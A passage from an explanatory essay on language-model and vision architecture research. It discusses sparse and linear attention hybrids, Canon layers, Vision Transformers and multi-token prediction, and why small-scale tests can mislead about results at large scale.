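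The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so its compute grows with the square of the length, but it uses far fewer heads. If its vectors have 128 entries, as the other attention vectors do, Lai and colleagues' formula implies that attention takes about half the usual compute at 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth at 128,000 and a twenty-eighth at a million. The last figure matches the 28.4-fold reduction they report.

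Choosing blocks, like choosing experts, provides no gradient, so the team trained the indexer to imitate the main attention's weights. They worked out the details on a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. Without some changes, training broke down or the model slowly got worse on short texts. For example, attention patterns change quickly early in training, and the untrained indexer picks blocks almost at random. The team solved this by starting with a short period of full attention.

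In the pilot, the model did better on short texts when the indexer also contributed its own output to the layer. The team tested this again on a larger model, after adding the period of full attention at the start. The larger model did about as well without the indexer's output, so they removed it.

The main test used models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, all trained on 3 trillion tokens. One model used full attention throughout. Another used sparse attention for all but the first 40 billion tokens. A third started with full attention and switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

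| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The full-attention model and the model that was sparse from the start had nearly identical training losses. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. Conversion therefore worked far better than it had with sliding windows. One plausible reason is that a head that retrieves distant information can still do so under sparse attention, as long as the indexer finds the right block. In the pilot, a fixed window with the same token budget was also worse than the learned selection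 at predicting text from agent tasks.

These tests have some of the weaknesses Sun had described. They include MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, on which the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention, and both sparse models scored slightly lower on BIG-Bench Hard. Lai and colleagues tested the models only after pretraining, before reinforcement learning, the stage that had exposed M1's precision problems. They also acknowledge a remaining gap in retrieval from long texts. However, they compared designs in a large model, trained one version from scratch and included tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, all of which supports the result.

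M3 is about four times as large as the test models. MiniMax lists it at roughly 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active. In its announcement of M3, MiniMax claimed only that sparse attention had matched full attention on the "vast majority" of capabilities. M4, released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses a revised version of sparse attention in all 68 attention layers. MiniMax adopted the revision mainly because the chips available to it have little fast memory. The company's continued use of sparse attention is good evidence that it finds the design worthwhile, but the design could be worthwhile even if full attention were slightly better.

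### Olmo Hybrid

Other developers have had better results with hybrids that use linear layers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared such a model with Olmo 3, an open Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In their hybrid, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory like this:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and the model computes α_t and β_t, both between 0 and 1, for each token. Setting α_t to 1 and β_t to 0 gives plain linear attention, which only adds to the memory. Gated DeltaNet can also erase from it. When β_t is 0.5, it removes everything stored under the key k_t before writing the new value there, and α_t lets the rest of the memory fade.

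Merrill and colleagues expected a hybrid to do more than save compute. Transformers have trouble following a long series of changes, such as repeated swaps of a program's variables, while recurrent layers have trouble recalling one entry from a long list. On small artificial programs that required both skills, the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the programs grew, while both pure designs got worse.

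To see whether this helps with ordinary text, they trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted each design's loss to E + A/N^p + B/D^q, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents did not differ significantly between designs. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid had a significantly lower data coefficient B (83.7 against 94.9) and a slightly lower A (70.1 against 71.8).

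These coefficients can be turned into a compute-equivalent gain. When p = q, the best split of compute makes the two terms equal, and the reducible loss is proportional to √(AB)·C^(−p/2). If the two designs also share the same irreducible loss, the hybrid's gain is

(A₁B₁ / A₂B₂)^(1/p) = (71.8 × 94.9 / (70.1 × 83.7))^(1/0.22) ≈ 2

at every budget, where A₁ and B₁ belong to the Transformer. The evidence for this gain is less certain than the coefficients suggest. When Merrill and colleagues let all the constants vary, they predicted a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid at 10^22 FLOPs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

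Their larger run supports the prediction. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed 35 percent fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, a gain of about 1.5 times, and 49 percent fewer to reach the same MMLU score. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts.

However, Olmo 3 already uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers, and the hybrid replaced only those layers. The 7-billion-parameter test therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet works better than sliding windows, but not that it works better than full attention. Gated DeltaNet's advantage on long texts is consistent with MiniMax's poor results from sliding windows.

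The same study includes a linear hybrid that won at small sizes and then lost. It used Mamba2, a recurrent layer whose memory fades but which cannot erase what is stored under a particular key. Merrill and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from mathematics, code and question-answering tests, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Design | 60M | 190M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
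| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.921 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The Mamba2 hybrid beat the Transformer at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters but fell behind at 1 billion. This may be a real reversal, but it appears at only one size. From 760 million to 1 billion, the Transformer improved by 0.065, almost twice as much as in the previous step, while the Mamba2 hybrid improved at about its usual pace. Designs with the same nominal size also differ in actual parameter count, so an unusually good Transformer configuration at 1 billion could explain part of the change.

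### Reasoning after fine-tuning

The hybrid's advantage was less consistent after fine-tuning. Merrill and colleagues trained it on nearly the same worked solutions as Olmo 3. It scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on two sets of hard mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning, AIME 2025 (55.2 against 57.6) and Omega (35.1 against 37.8). After the last stage of fine-tuning, the hybrid was further behind on AIME 2025 (10.2 against 20.4) and also trailed on BIG-Bench Hard (57.3 against 69.3).

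This resembles the weakness MiniMax described, but the architecture is not the only possible cause. The team had developed its fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and expected that adapting the data to the hybrid would help. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply under some software settings, probably because small rounding errors built up as the model updated its memory. Storing that memory at higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level. MiniMax had also run into precision problems with M1, so part of a linear hybrid's apparent weakness in reasoning may come from the way the software runs it.

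### Hybrids in production

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear use relatives of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, it scored 90.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 85.0 for Olmo Hybrid using its best method of adapting to long texts. They had no version of Kimi Linear with full attention in every layer, and Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid were trained on different data, so this result shows only that a hybrid can retrieve well from long texts.

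Alibaba kept the hybrid design for Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, which suggests that the company had not found a weakness serious enough to abandon it. A later Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, introduced a form of sparse attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). MiniMax had moved to sparse attention a few months earlier.

### Designs, tests or scale?

MiniMax's Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention, while newer hybrids use layers that can overwrite what they have stored. Results with Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet suggest that this difference matters. Two hybrids using these layers had the same share of full attention, but at 1 billion parameters one did better than the Transformer and the other did worse. A failure of Lightning Attention is therefore weak evidence against Gated DeltaNet.

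The choice of tests explains at least as much. In both groups' experiments, hybrids usually did well on pretraining loss and general knowledge. Hybrids with sliding windows had trouble with very long texts, and those with linear layers had trouble with multi-step reasoning. Neither problem necessarily depends on model size. Researchers can test retrieval from long texts in fairly small models, though hard reasoning problems give little information until a model can solve some of them.

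The role of scale is the least certain. MiniMax reported a weakness that appeared as its hybrids grew but gave no measurements, and its detailed comparisons each used a single large size. Merrill and colleagues measured several sizes up to 1 billion parameters before their run at 7 billion, but M2 has 230 billion. Sun also warned that architectures respond differently to different data, so a result could reverse when the data mixture changes a month later. To separate scale from these other causes, researchers would need to train a hybrid and a full-attention model from scratch on the same data at several large sizes, and give both the same tests after fine-tuning.

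## Canon layers: a gain that small training runs did not show

Small tests can fail to reveal a benefit, just as MiniMax's failed to reveal a weakness in its hybrid models. Canon layers mix information between neighbouring tokens. They made no clear difference to test scores in standard Transformers with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. In models of the same size trained on better text, and ten times as much of it, Canon layers improved every summary score. The benefit had already appeared in much smaller models trained on artificial tasks.

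### Mixing neighbouring tokens

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, named Canon layers after the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a delay. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector h_t a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊗ h_t + w₁ ⊗ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊗ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊗ h_(t−3)

The vectors w₀ to w₃ are parameters shared across all positions. This kind of operation is called a short convolution. Allen-Zhu's full design uses it at four points in each Transformer layer: before the attention block; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward block; and inside the feed-forward block. Together they add 0.15 percent to the parameter count of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.07 percent at 8 billion. The share falls because the number of parameters in a Canon layer grows in proportion to the length of the vectors,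 while the number in the model's main matrices grows with the square of that length.

Attention can already move information between neighbouring tokens, but it does so inefficiently. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict "B". The first A cannot carry information about B, because a token cannot attend to later ones. A Transformer therefore normally uses two layers. The first copies A into B's position, and the second finds that position and retrieves B. A Canon layer can do the copying, so attention only has to find the position and retrieve B. When Allen-Zhu trained one-layer networks to copy 500 tokens, a plain Transformer needed vectors of at least 128 entries, while one with Canon layers needed only 16.

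### Primer

An automated search had found a similar change four years earlier. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) started from copies of the Transformer, altered them at random and kept the variants that predicted text best after a fixed amount of training. The search evaluated about 25,000 candidates of around 35 million parameters. Most of the winner's advantage came from two changes. The more helpful one squared the output of the activation function in the feed-forward block, and the other added a convolution over three tokens after the queries, keys and values.

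The design that won the search also had narrower vectors and much wider feed-forward blocks, which helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. Another change multiplied some vectors by −1.12 and had no effect. The version that So and colleagues recommended leaves out both changes.

So and colleagues then trained models with 23 to 385 million parameters. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the scaling lines for Primer and the Transformer were roughly parallel, so the compute-equivalent gain was about the same at every scale. At 537 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute to match Google's T5 design, but only 2 times less to match a baseline with RMSNorm and SwiGLU. At a fixed model size, the savings grew with longer training, and So and colleagues warned that researchers could inflate them by training the baseline for longer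 than made sense.

Many linear models, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, also contain a short convolution. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, performance fell to that of gated linear attention, a simpler design that lets its memory fade but cannot erase individual entries. Allen-Zhu learned of Primer only after publishing the first version of the Canon study. In the artificial tests, Canon layers placed outside the attention calculation worked better than Primer's convolutions inside it.

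### Five artificial tasks

Allen-Zhu compared designs on five tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. For four of the tasks, the largest models had 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries, the same shape as the smallest GPT-2.

| Task | What the model must do | Improvement from Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links between items | 2 to 4 times as many steps |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | Networks about 30% larger |
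| Capo | Memorize facts from invented biographies | 10 to 15% more stored |
| Mano | Calculate the result of an arithmetic expression | Expressions about 30% longer |
| Lano | Write sentences that follow an artificial grammar | Better results on harder grammars |

In Depo, the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "C leads to A" and "A leads to F", and has to name the item that comes a given number of steps after a starting item. It must answer without writing down the steps in between. After training on chains of up to eight steps, the plain Transformer almost always answered four-step questions wrong. With Canon layers, it answered more than half of the eight-step questions correctly.

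Ordinary text makes such differences hard to see, because it contains few problems that require several steps, and small models of any design mostly guess at them. In Depo, every example exercises the skill, one-step examples prepare the model for two-step ones, and the supply of new examples is unlimited. One design may then reach 90 percent while another stays at 5 percent. Chance still affects the results, and on Mano some smaller models did better than larger ones, so Allen-Zhu looked for patterns across four model sizes and three levels of difficulty.

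Saving one attention layer can't explain a gain of two to four times in the number of steps. The learning curves suggest another reason. In some cases, models learned one-step questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, and those with Canon layers learned faster only when questions took more steps. Adding Canon layers to the first layer alone gave only a small part of the benefit. Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers give the training signal a short path back to earlier tokens, so that the lower layers can adjust to what the later steps need. If this is right, Canon layers speed up learning, and a plain Transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

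### From 100 billion tokens to a trillion

The same study included tests of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a common scale for academic work. Retraining a model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 4 points on one word-prediction test and 9 points on one retrieval test. Canon layers clearly helped some weak designs, such as a Transformer without position encoding, but a standard Transformer scored about the same with and without them.

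Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, repeated the comparison with 64 larger training runs. The code and results were public by December 2025, and the paper followed in November 2026. Sixteen of the runs were Transformers:

| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 tests, plain → Canon | MMLU, plain → Canon | Tokens saved | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25.5% | 1.34 |
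| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 36.7% | 1.58 |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32.0% | 1.47 |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 27.7% | 1.38 |

"Tokens saved" is the share of training that the Canon model could skip and still reach the plain model's final MMLU score. The two models are almost the same size, so a saving of 27.7 percent corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1/(1 − 0.277), or about 1.38. The gain shows no clear trend with model size.

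The estimated saving could be too high, because MMLU scores jumped by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints and a Canon model may have reached the target early by luck. Smoothing the curve at 8 billion parameters changed the saving very little, to between 25.5 and 28.1 percent, but the estimates at 1.3 billion are much less stable. The estimate could also be too low, because the plain model had finished lowering its learning rate, which usually improves scores, and the Canon model had not. A Canon run planned to end at that point would probably have saved more.

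Canon layers also make each training step slower. The first implementation added about 13 percent to the time per step, so training on 30 percent fewer tokens took about 20 percent less time. A newer implementation added only 2 to 3 percent in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model.

The gain first appeared when the training data changed while the model stayed at 1.3 billion parameters. The new runs used more tokens and a better dataset, and Allen-Zhu can't tell which of the two mattered. The new tests also included MMLU, which the earlier ones did not. So it is unclear whether the benefit grew with training or was there all along, hidden by noise.

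Comparing pretraining loss might have settled this, since loss varies much less between seeds than test scores do. Such comparisons had already shown the benefit of Primer's convolutions in small models trained on ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, Canon layers lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by almost 0.04 per word. In Google's 2021 retest, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.005, though for a different kind of loss. If the benefit of Canon layers was already that large at 100 billion tokens, comparing losses carefully could probably have detected it.

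### Seeds, baselines and position encoding

One run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates and did not repeat runs with new seeds. The Canon model had the higher average in all eight matched pairs of Transformers. In each setting, even the worst Canon run beat the best plain run, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. If Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of Canon winning all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs are not fully independent, however, because runs in the same setting share a seed and data order. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain.

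A weak baseline is unlikely to explain the gain. The plain 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same number of tokens. Allen-Zhu points out that the Canon model matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fifteenth of the training tokens. Most of that reduction must come from the data and training settings, because the plain model was nearly as good. It averaged 62.6 on ten tests, compared with 63.6 for the Canon model and 63.2 for Llama 3.1.

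A more serious complication is that the recipe also changes the position encoding. The plain Transformers apply rotary encoding to all of each query and key, while the Canon models apply it to only a quarter. In the artificial tests, this reduction improved Canon models further. The effects of the two changes can't be separated in the large Transformer runs, and the new encoding may explain much of the improvement on long texts. When 1.3-billion-parameter models had to find a fact among 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy rose from 39.8 to 93.1 percent with the recipe. Those prompts could be slightly longer than any text in training, and full rotary encoding often works badly beyond the training length.

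The other 48 runs are a cleaner test, because they used linear models, which have no explicit position encoding. These models already had a short convolution, and Allen-Zhu added Canon layers at the three remaining points. With gated linear attention, the average score rose by 2.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.2 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 8 billion. The saving in tokens dropped from 62 to 40 to 24 percent, so the compute-equivalent gain fell from about 2.6 to 1.3. Canon layers therefore help without any change in position encoding, but in this design the advantage shrinks as the model grows. Models of every size trained on a trillion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter, which could be part of the reason.

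Canon layers also changed the ranking of the linear models. Gated DeltaNet, which can erase what it has stored, scored higher than gated linear attention at every size when neither had Canon layers. When both had them, their averages differed by at most 0.3 points and their training losses were almost the same. Much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage on these tests may therefore come from mixing nearby tokens rather than from better control of memory. At 8 billion parameters, though, the original gap was only 0.4 points, and Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU.

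### Finding a birth year

On the 13 standard tests, most of the linear models matched or beat the plain Transformer. They were much worse at finding facts in a text. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for the first person's year. Guessing among the five would be right 20 percent of the time. These are the results at 8 billion parameters:

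| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 tokens | At least 99.5% | 94.9 to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

At 500 tokens, the failure is mild in the largest models but severe in some smaller ones, where accuracy fell as low as 72.5 percent. Lack of memory is probably not the cause, since five names and years take up a tiny part of what these networks can store. But the question comes last, so a linear model, unlike a Transformer, must learn to keep the facts before the question identifies which one it needs.

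Common measures gave little or no sign of this weakness. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain Transformer. All the models scored at least 99.4 percent on a popular retrieval test with 500 tokens of text, but there the models had to find a sentence about a "special magic number", which stands out from the surrounding text in a way that a birth year does not.

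### Questions that take two steps

In a harder version, the model reads three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. It must give the birth year of one of the people whose year is not given directly. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Without unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 percent, and every other model stayed within 5 points of the guessing rate. Most of the Transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

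The models had to answer immediately. A model that first writes down the matching person's name turns the problem into two one-step questions, so we can infer little from these results about assistants that reason in writing. The results do limit what the large runs can confirm, because the biggest gain in the artificial tests was in the number of steps a model could follow, and none of the large models could reliably follow even two.

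### How good were the predictions?

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from small models and reports that the large runs confirmed six. The large runs could not test the seventh, that linear models are slower than Transformers at learning to follow several steps. The evidence for one of the six, about a change to the linear models' output, comes from separate runs that the paper does not report.

The central finding, that Canon layers improve Transformers, was a prediction at least in the sense that the small-scale study appeared in May 2025, before the large Transformers became public in July. The comparison between gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet is less convincing as a prediction, because Allen-Zhu added it to the small-scale study after the version that NeurIPS accepted. Allen-Zhu also concluded from the small tests that Canon layers never hurt linear models, but at 1.3 billion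 parameters they lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, and the deficit lasted through the second half of training.

The choice of tasks could favour Canon layers. Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, used them to develop the layers and then ran all the experiments alone. Several tasks list pairs of related items next to each other, which suits a layer that mixes neighbours. However, Canon layers also helped in a version of Depo where each pair spanned 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that one Canon layer covers. The code, settings and results are public, as are the 16 large Transformers, so other researchers can check much of the work. But we can't tell from one successful design how often a design that does best on these artificial tests fails in large models.

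### Inkling and Marin

Two much larger open models have since adopted short convolutions. Thinking Machines Lab released the first, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), it has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 10^25 FLOPs, more than 200 times the compute of Allen-Zhu's largest runs. Each layer applies separate four-token convolutions to the keys, the values, the attention block's output and the expert block's output. Allen-Zhu notes that the other model, Marin 535B, uses them on the keys and on the outputs of the two blocks.

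Like Allen-Zhu, Hugging Face says the convolutions help by freeing the larger blocks from handling local information. Inkling's developers evidently expected them to be worth including in a very expensive run. But Raschka points out in notes on the model's architecture that the release contains no test of Inkling without the convolutions, so their effect at that scale is unknown.

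## Vision Transformers and multi-token prediction: worse when small, better when large

Vision Transformers and multi-token prediction clearly did worse than the standard methods in small tests but outperformed them at larger scale. Repeating the small tests would only have strengthened the case for rejecting the new methods, unlike with Canon layers, where noise hid the benefit. The scale at which the ranking changed depended heavily on the training recipe and the choice of test.

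### An image as a sequence of patches

Before 2020, most image recognition systems were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that learns to detect an ear in one corner will also detect it in another. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

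A Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from data. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in total. A parameter matrix turns these numbers into a vector that the Transformer handles like a token. The model also adds a learned vector for each position, but at the start of training these vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours. Attention can connect any two patches from the first layer.

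### A ranking that reversed with more images

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, pretrained Vision Transformers on three collections of labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories. They compared them with ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections. The strongest came from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, and had 928 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each model classified correctly:

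| Pretraining data | Images | ResNet (928M) | ViT-Base (86M) | ViT-Large (307M) | ViT-Huge (632M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 81.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M (private, Google) | 303 million | 87.5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

The ResNet led clearly with 1.3 million images and narrowly with 14 million, but ViT-Huge overtook it with 303 million, even though the ResNet had the advantage of being fine-tuned on larger images. With larger images and averaged parameters, ViT-Large reached 87.8 after pretraining on JFT-300M, and ViT-Huge reached 88.6. When pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base, so a researcher who tried a bigger model after the poor result would have been discouraged further.

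Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. A small Vision Transformer was much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

For Vision Transformers, the number of different images mattered more than the amount of compute. When every model trained on all of JFT-300M, the Vision Transformers were ahead of the ResNets even at the smallest budget. Interpolating between the ResNets' ImageNet scores shows that a ResNet would need roughly twice the compute to match a Vision Transformer at every budget from 5.5 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. A test with little compute could have found the advantage, provided it used a large and varied dataset.

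In the same experiments, hybrids that passed the image through a ResNet before the Transformer did better than pure Vision Transformers at small compute budgets, but this gain disappeared at larger ones. By the same kind of interpolation, the smallest hybrid had a gain of about 2.7 over a pure Vision Transformer, while the largest used slightly more compute than ViT-Large to reach the same ImageNet accuracy.

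### A better recipe for the Transformer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that Transformers generalize poorly without enough data. Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained a network with the same architecture as ViT-Base on ImageNet-1k alone. Their model, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for the original at the same image size, and this improvement came from how it was trained.

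Touvron and colleagues randomly distorted the training images, blended pairs of images together with their labels, skipped random layers during training, and used a much weaker penalty on large parameters. Changing one part of this recipe could greatly reduce accuracy. Switching to another common optimizer lowered accuracy, measured before the final fine-tuning on larger images, from 81.8 to 74.5 percent. Without the random skipping of layers, accuracy fell to 3.4 percent, possibly because the other settings no longer suited the network.

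Convolutional networks also benefited from better training. With a similar recipe, one with 84 million parameters still scored slightly higher than DeiT on this dataset, 82.9 against 81.8 at the same image size, though it took about 20 percent longer to train.

DeiT improved further when it also learned to imitate the convolutional network's answers, a technique called distillation. With much longer training and larger images, it reached 85.2% accuracy, above the 84.2% ViT-Base reached after pretraining on JFT-300M. A convolutional teacher worked better than a Transformer teacher of about the same accuracy. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the student picks up some of the assumptions built into convolutions, which would partly make up for having few training images.

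### A better convolutional network

The advantage at large scale also depended on the comparison. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many studies had compared Vision Transformers with the original ResNet, by then an old design. They pretrained a newer convolutional network, the NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images and set its results beside published ones for Vision Transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset:

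| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, in TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that Vision Transformers are superior in a fair comparison. Their result makes a large advantage unlikely but can't rule out a small one. They estimated the Transformers' training times from speed tests on the same chips, for which they had optimized the NFNets, and acknowledged that NFNets run less well on other hardware. Three of the four researchers had helped to invent the NFNet. At around 90 percent accuracy, even a large difference in compute changes the score very little. ViT-G/14 took more than twice as long to train as ViT-g/14 and scored a quarter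 of a point higher.

An earlier paper, *CoAtNet* (2021), supports this. It lists an NFNet with 89.2 percent accuracy after pretraining on JFT-300M, higher than ViT-Huge pretrained on the same dataset. Its own model, which combines convolutions with attention, reached 90.9 percent after pretraining on the 3-billion-image version of JFT.

### How much was architecture?

Better training removed much of the Vision Transformer's disadvantage on small datasets, and its advantage on large ones mostly or entirely disappeared when it was compared with a better convolutional network. The remaining architectural effect is mainly the Transformer's greater need for data, or for substitutes such as distorted images and a convolutional teacher. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured a real reversal for the networks and settings they used, but the dataset size at which it happened was not fixed by the two architectures.

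The effects of architecture and training procedure are hard to separate because the two changed together. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) notes that convolutional networks and Transformers usually differ in both. The paper gradually modernizes a ResNet with design decisions borrowed from Transformers, using only standard convolutional parts. The resulting model, ConvNeXt, competed well with Transformers in accuracy and scaling.

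Both designs were still in use in 2026. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of vision models trained without labels. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) notes that this family includes both Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts, and chooses a ConvNeXt to detect changes in satellite images. According to *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), convolutional networks remain a strong and common choice for finding small defects in products.

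Newer evidence still favors Transformers in some settings. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained Transformers and convolutional networks on three-dimensional medical scans by hiding most of each scan and having the network fill it in. Larger Transformers did much better than small ones, but larger convolutional networks did not consistently improve. The two had complementary strengths on local and global tasks, so the team kept a small convolutional network and a large Transformer.

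### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction changes what a language model learns to do as well as its architecture. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens at once instead of only one. A shared stack of layers processes the text, and n output heads, each a single Transformer layer, use the result. Head i predicts the token i places ahead, and the training loss adds up all their errors:

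L_n = −Σ_t Σ_i log P_i(x_(t+i) | x_1, …, x_t), for i from 1 to n

To keep the number of parameters constant, the team removed one shared layer for every extra head. After training, users can discard the extra heads, which leaves an ordinary Transformer. They can also use the extra heads to draft several tokens, which the main head then checks together. This made a 7-billion-parameter model about three times as fast at writing code.

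Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the method helps by putting more weight on tokens that determine what follows. If a token is hard to predict and the tokens after it depend on it, those later tokens are also hard to predict for the heads that predict further ahead. By their count, such a token gets a weight of n(n+1)/2 in the loss, while an inconsequential one gets n. When n is 4, these weights are 10 and 4.

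### From harm to benefit

The team trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. These are the percentages of programming problems that they solved on the first attempt:

| Parameters | MBPP, 1 token | MBPP, 4 tokens | HumanEval, 1 token | HumanEval, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3B | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
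| 3B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7B | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Four-token prediction cut the MBPP score by almost half at 0.3 billion parameters but raised it by 17 percent at 13 billion. With one attempt at each problem, the method began to help between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. With 100 attempts, the four-token version was still behind on both tests at 1.3 billion and ahead on both at 3 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues think this pattern is likely why researchers had overlooked the method.

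Model size may not be the only reason multi-token prediction helped the larger models. All six models trained on at least 91 billion tokens. If each trained on exactly that many, the smallest got about 300 tokens per parameter and the largest only 7. The benefit could therefore depend partly on having little data for the model's size. In 7-billion-parameter models, four-token prediction raised the MBPP score by 3.8 points after 200 billion tokens of code but by 2.4 after a trillion, which included repeated passes over the same data.

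The results on ordinary text were weaker. At 7 billion parameters, two-token prediction made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and four-token prediction did slightly worse. Both improved summaries. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion.

### Small tests with different answers

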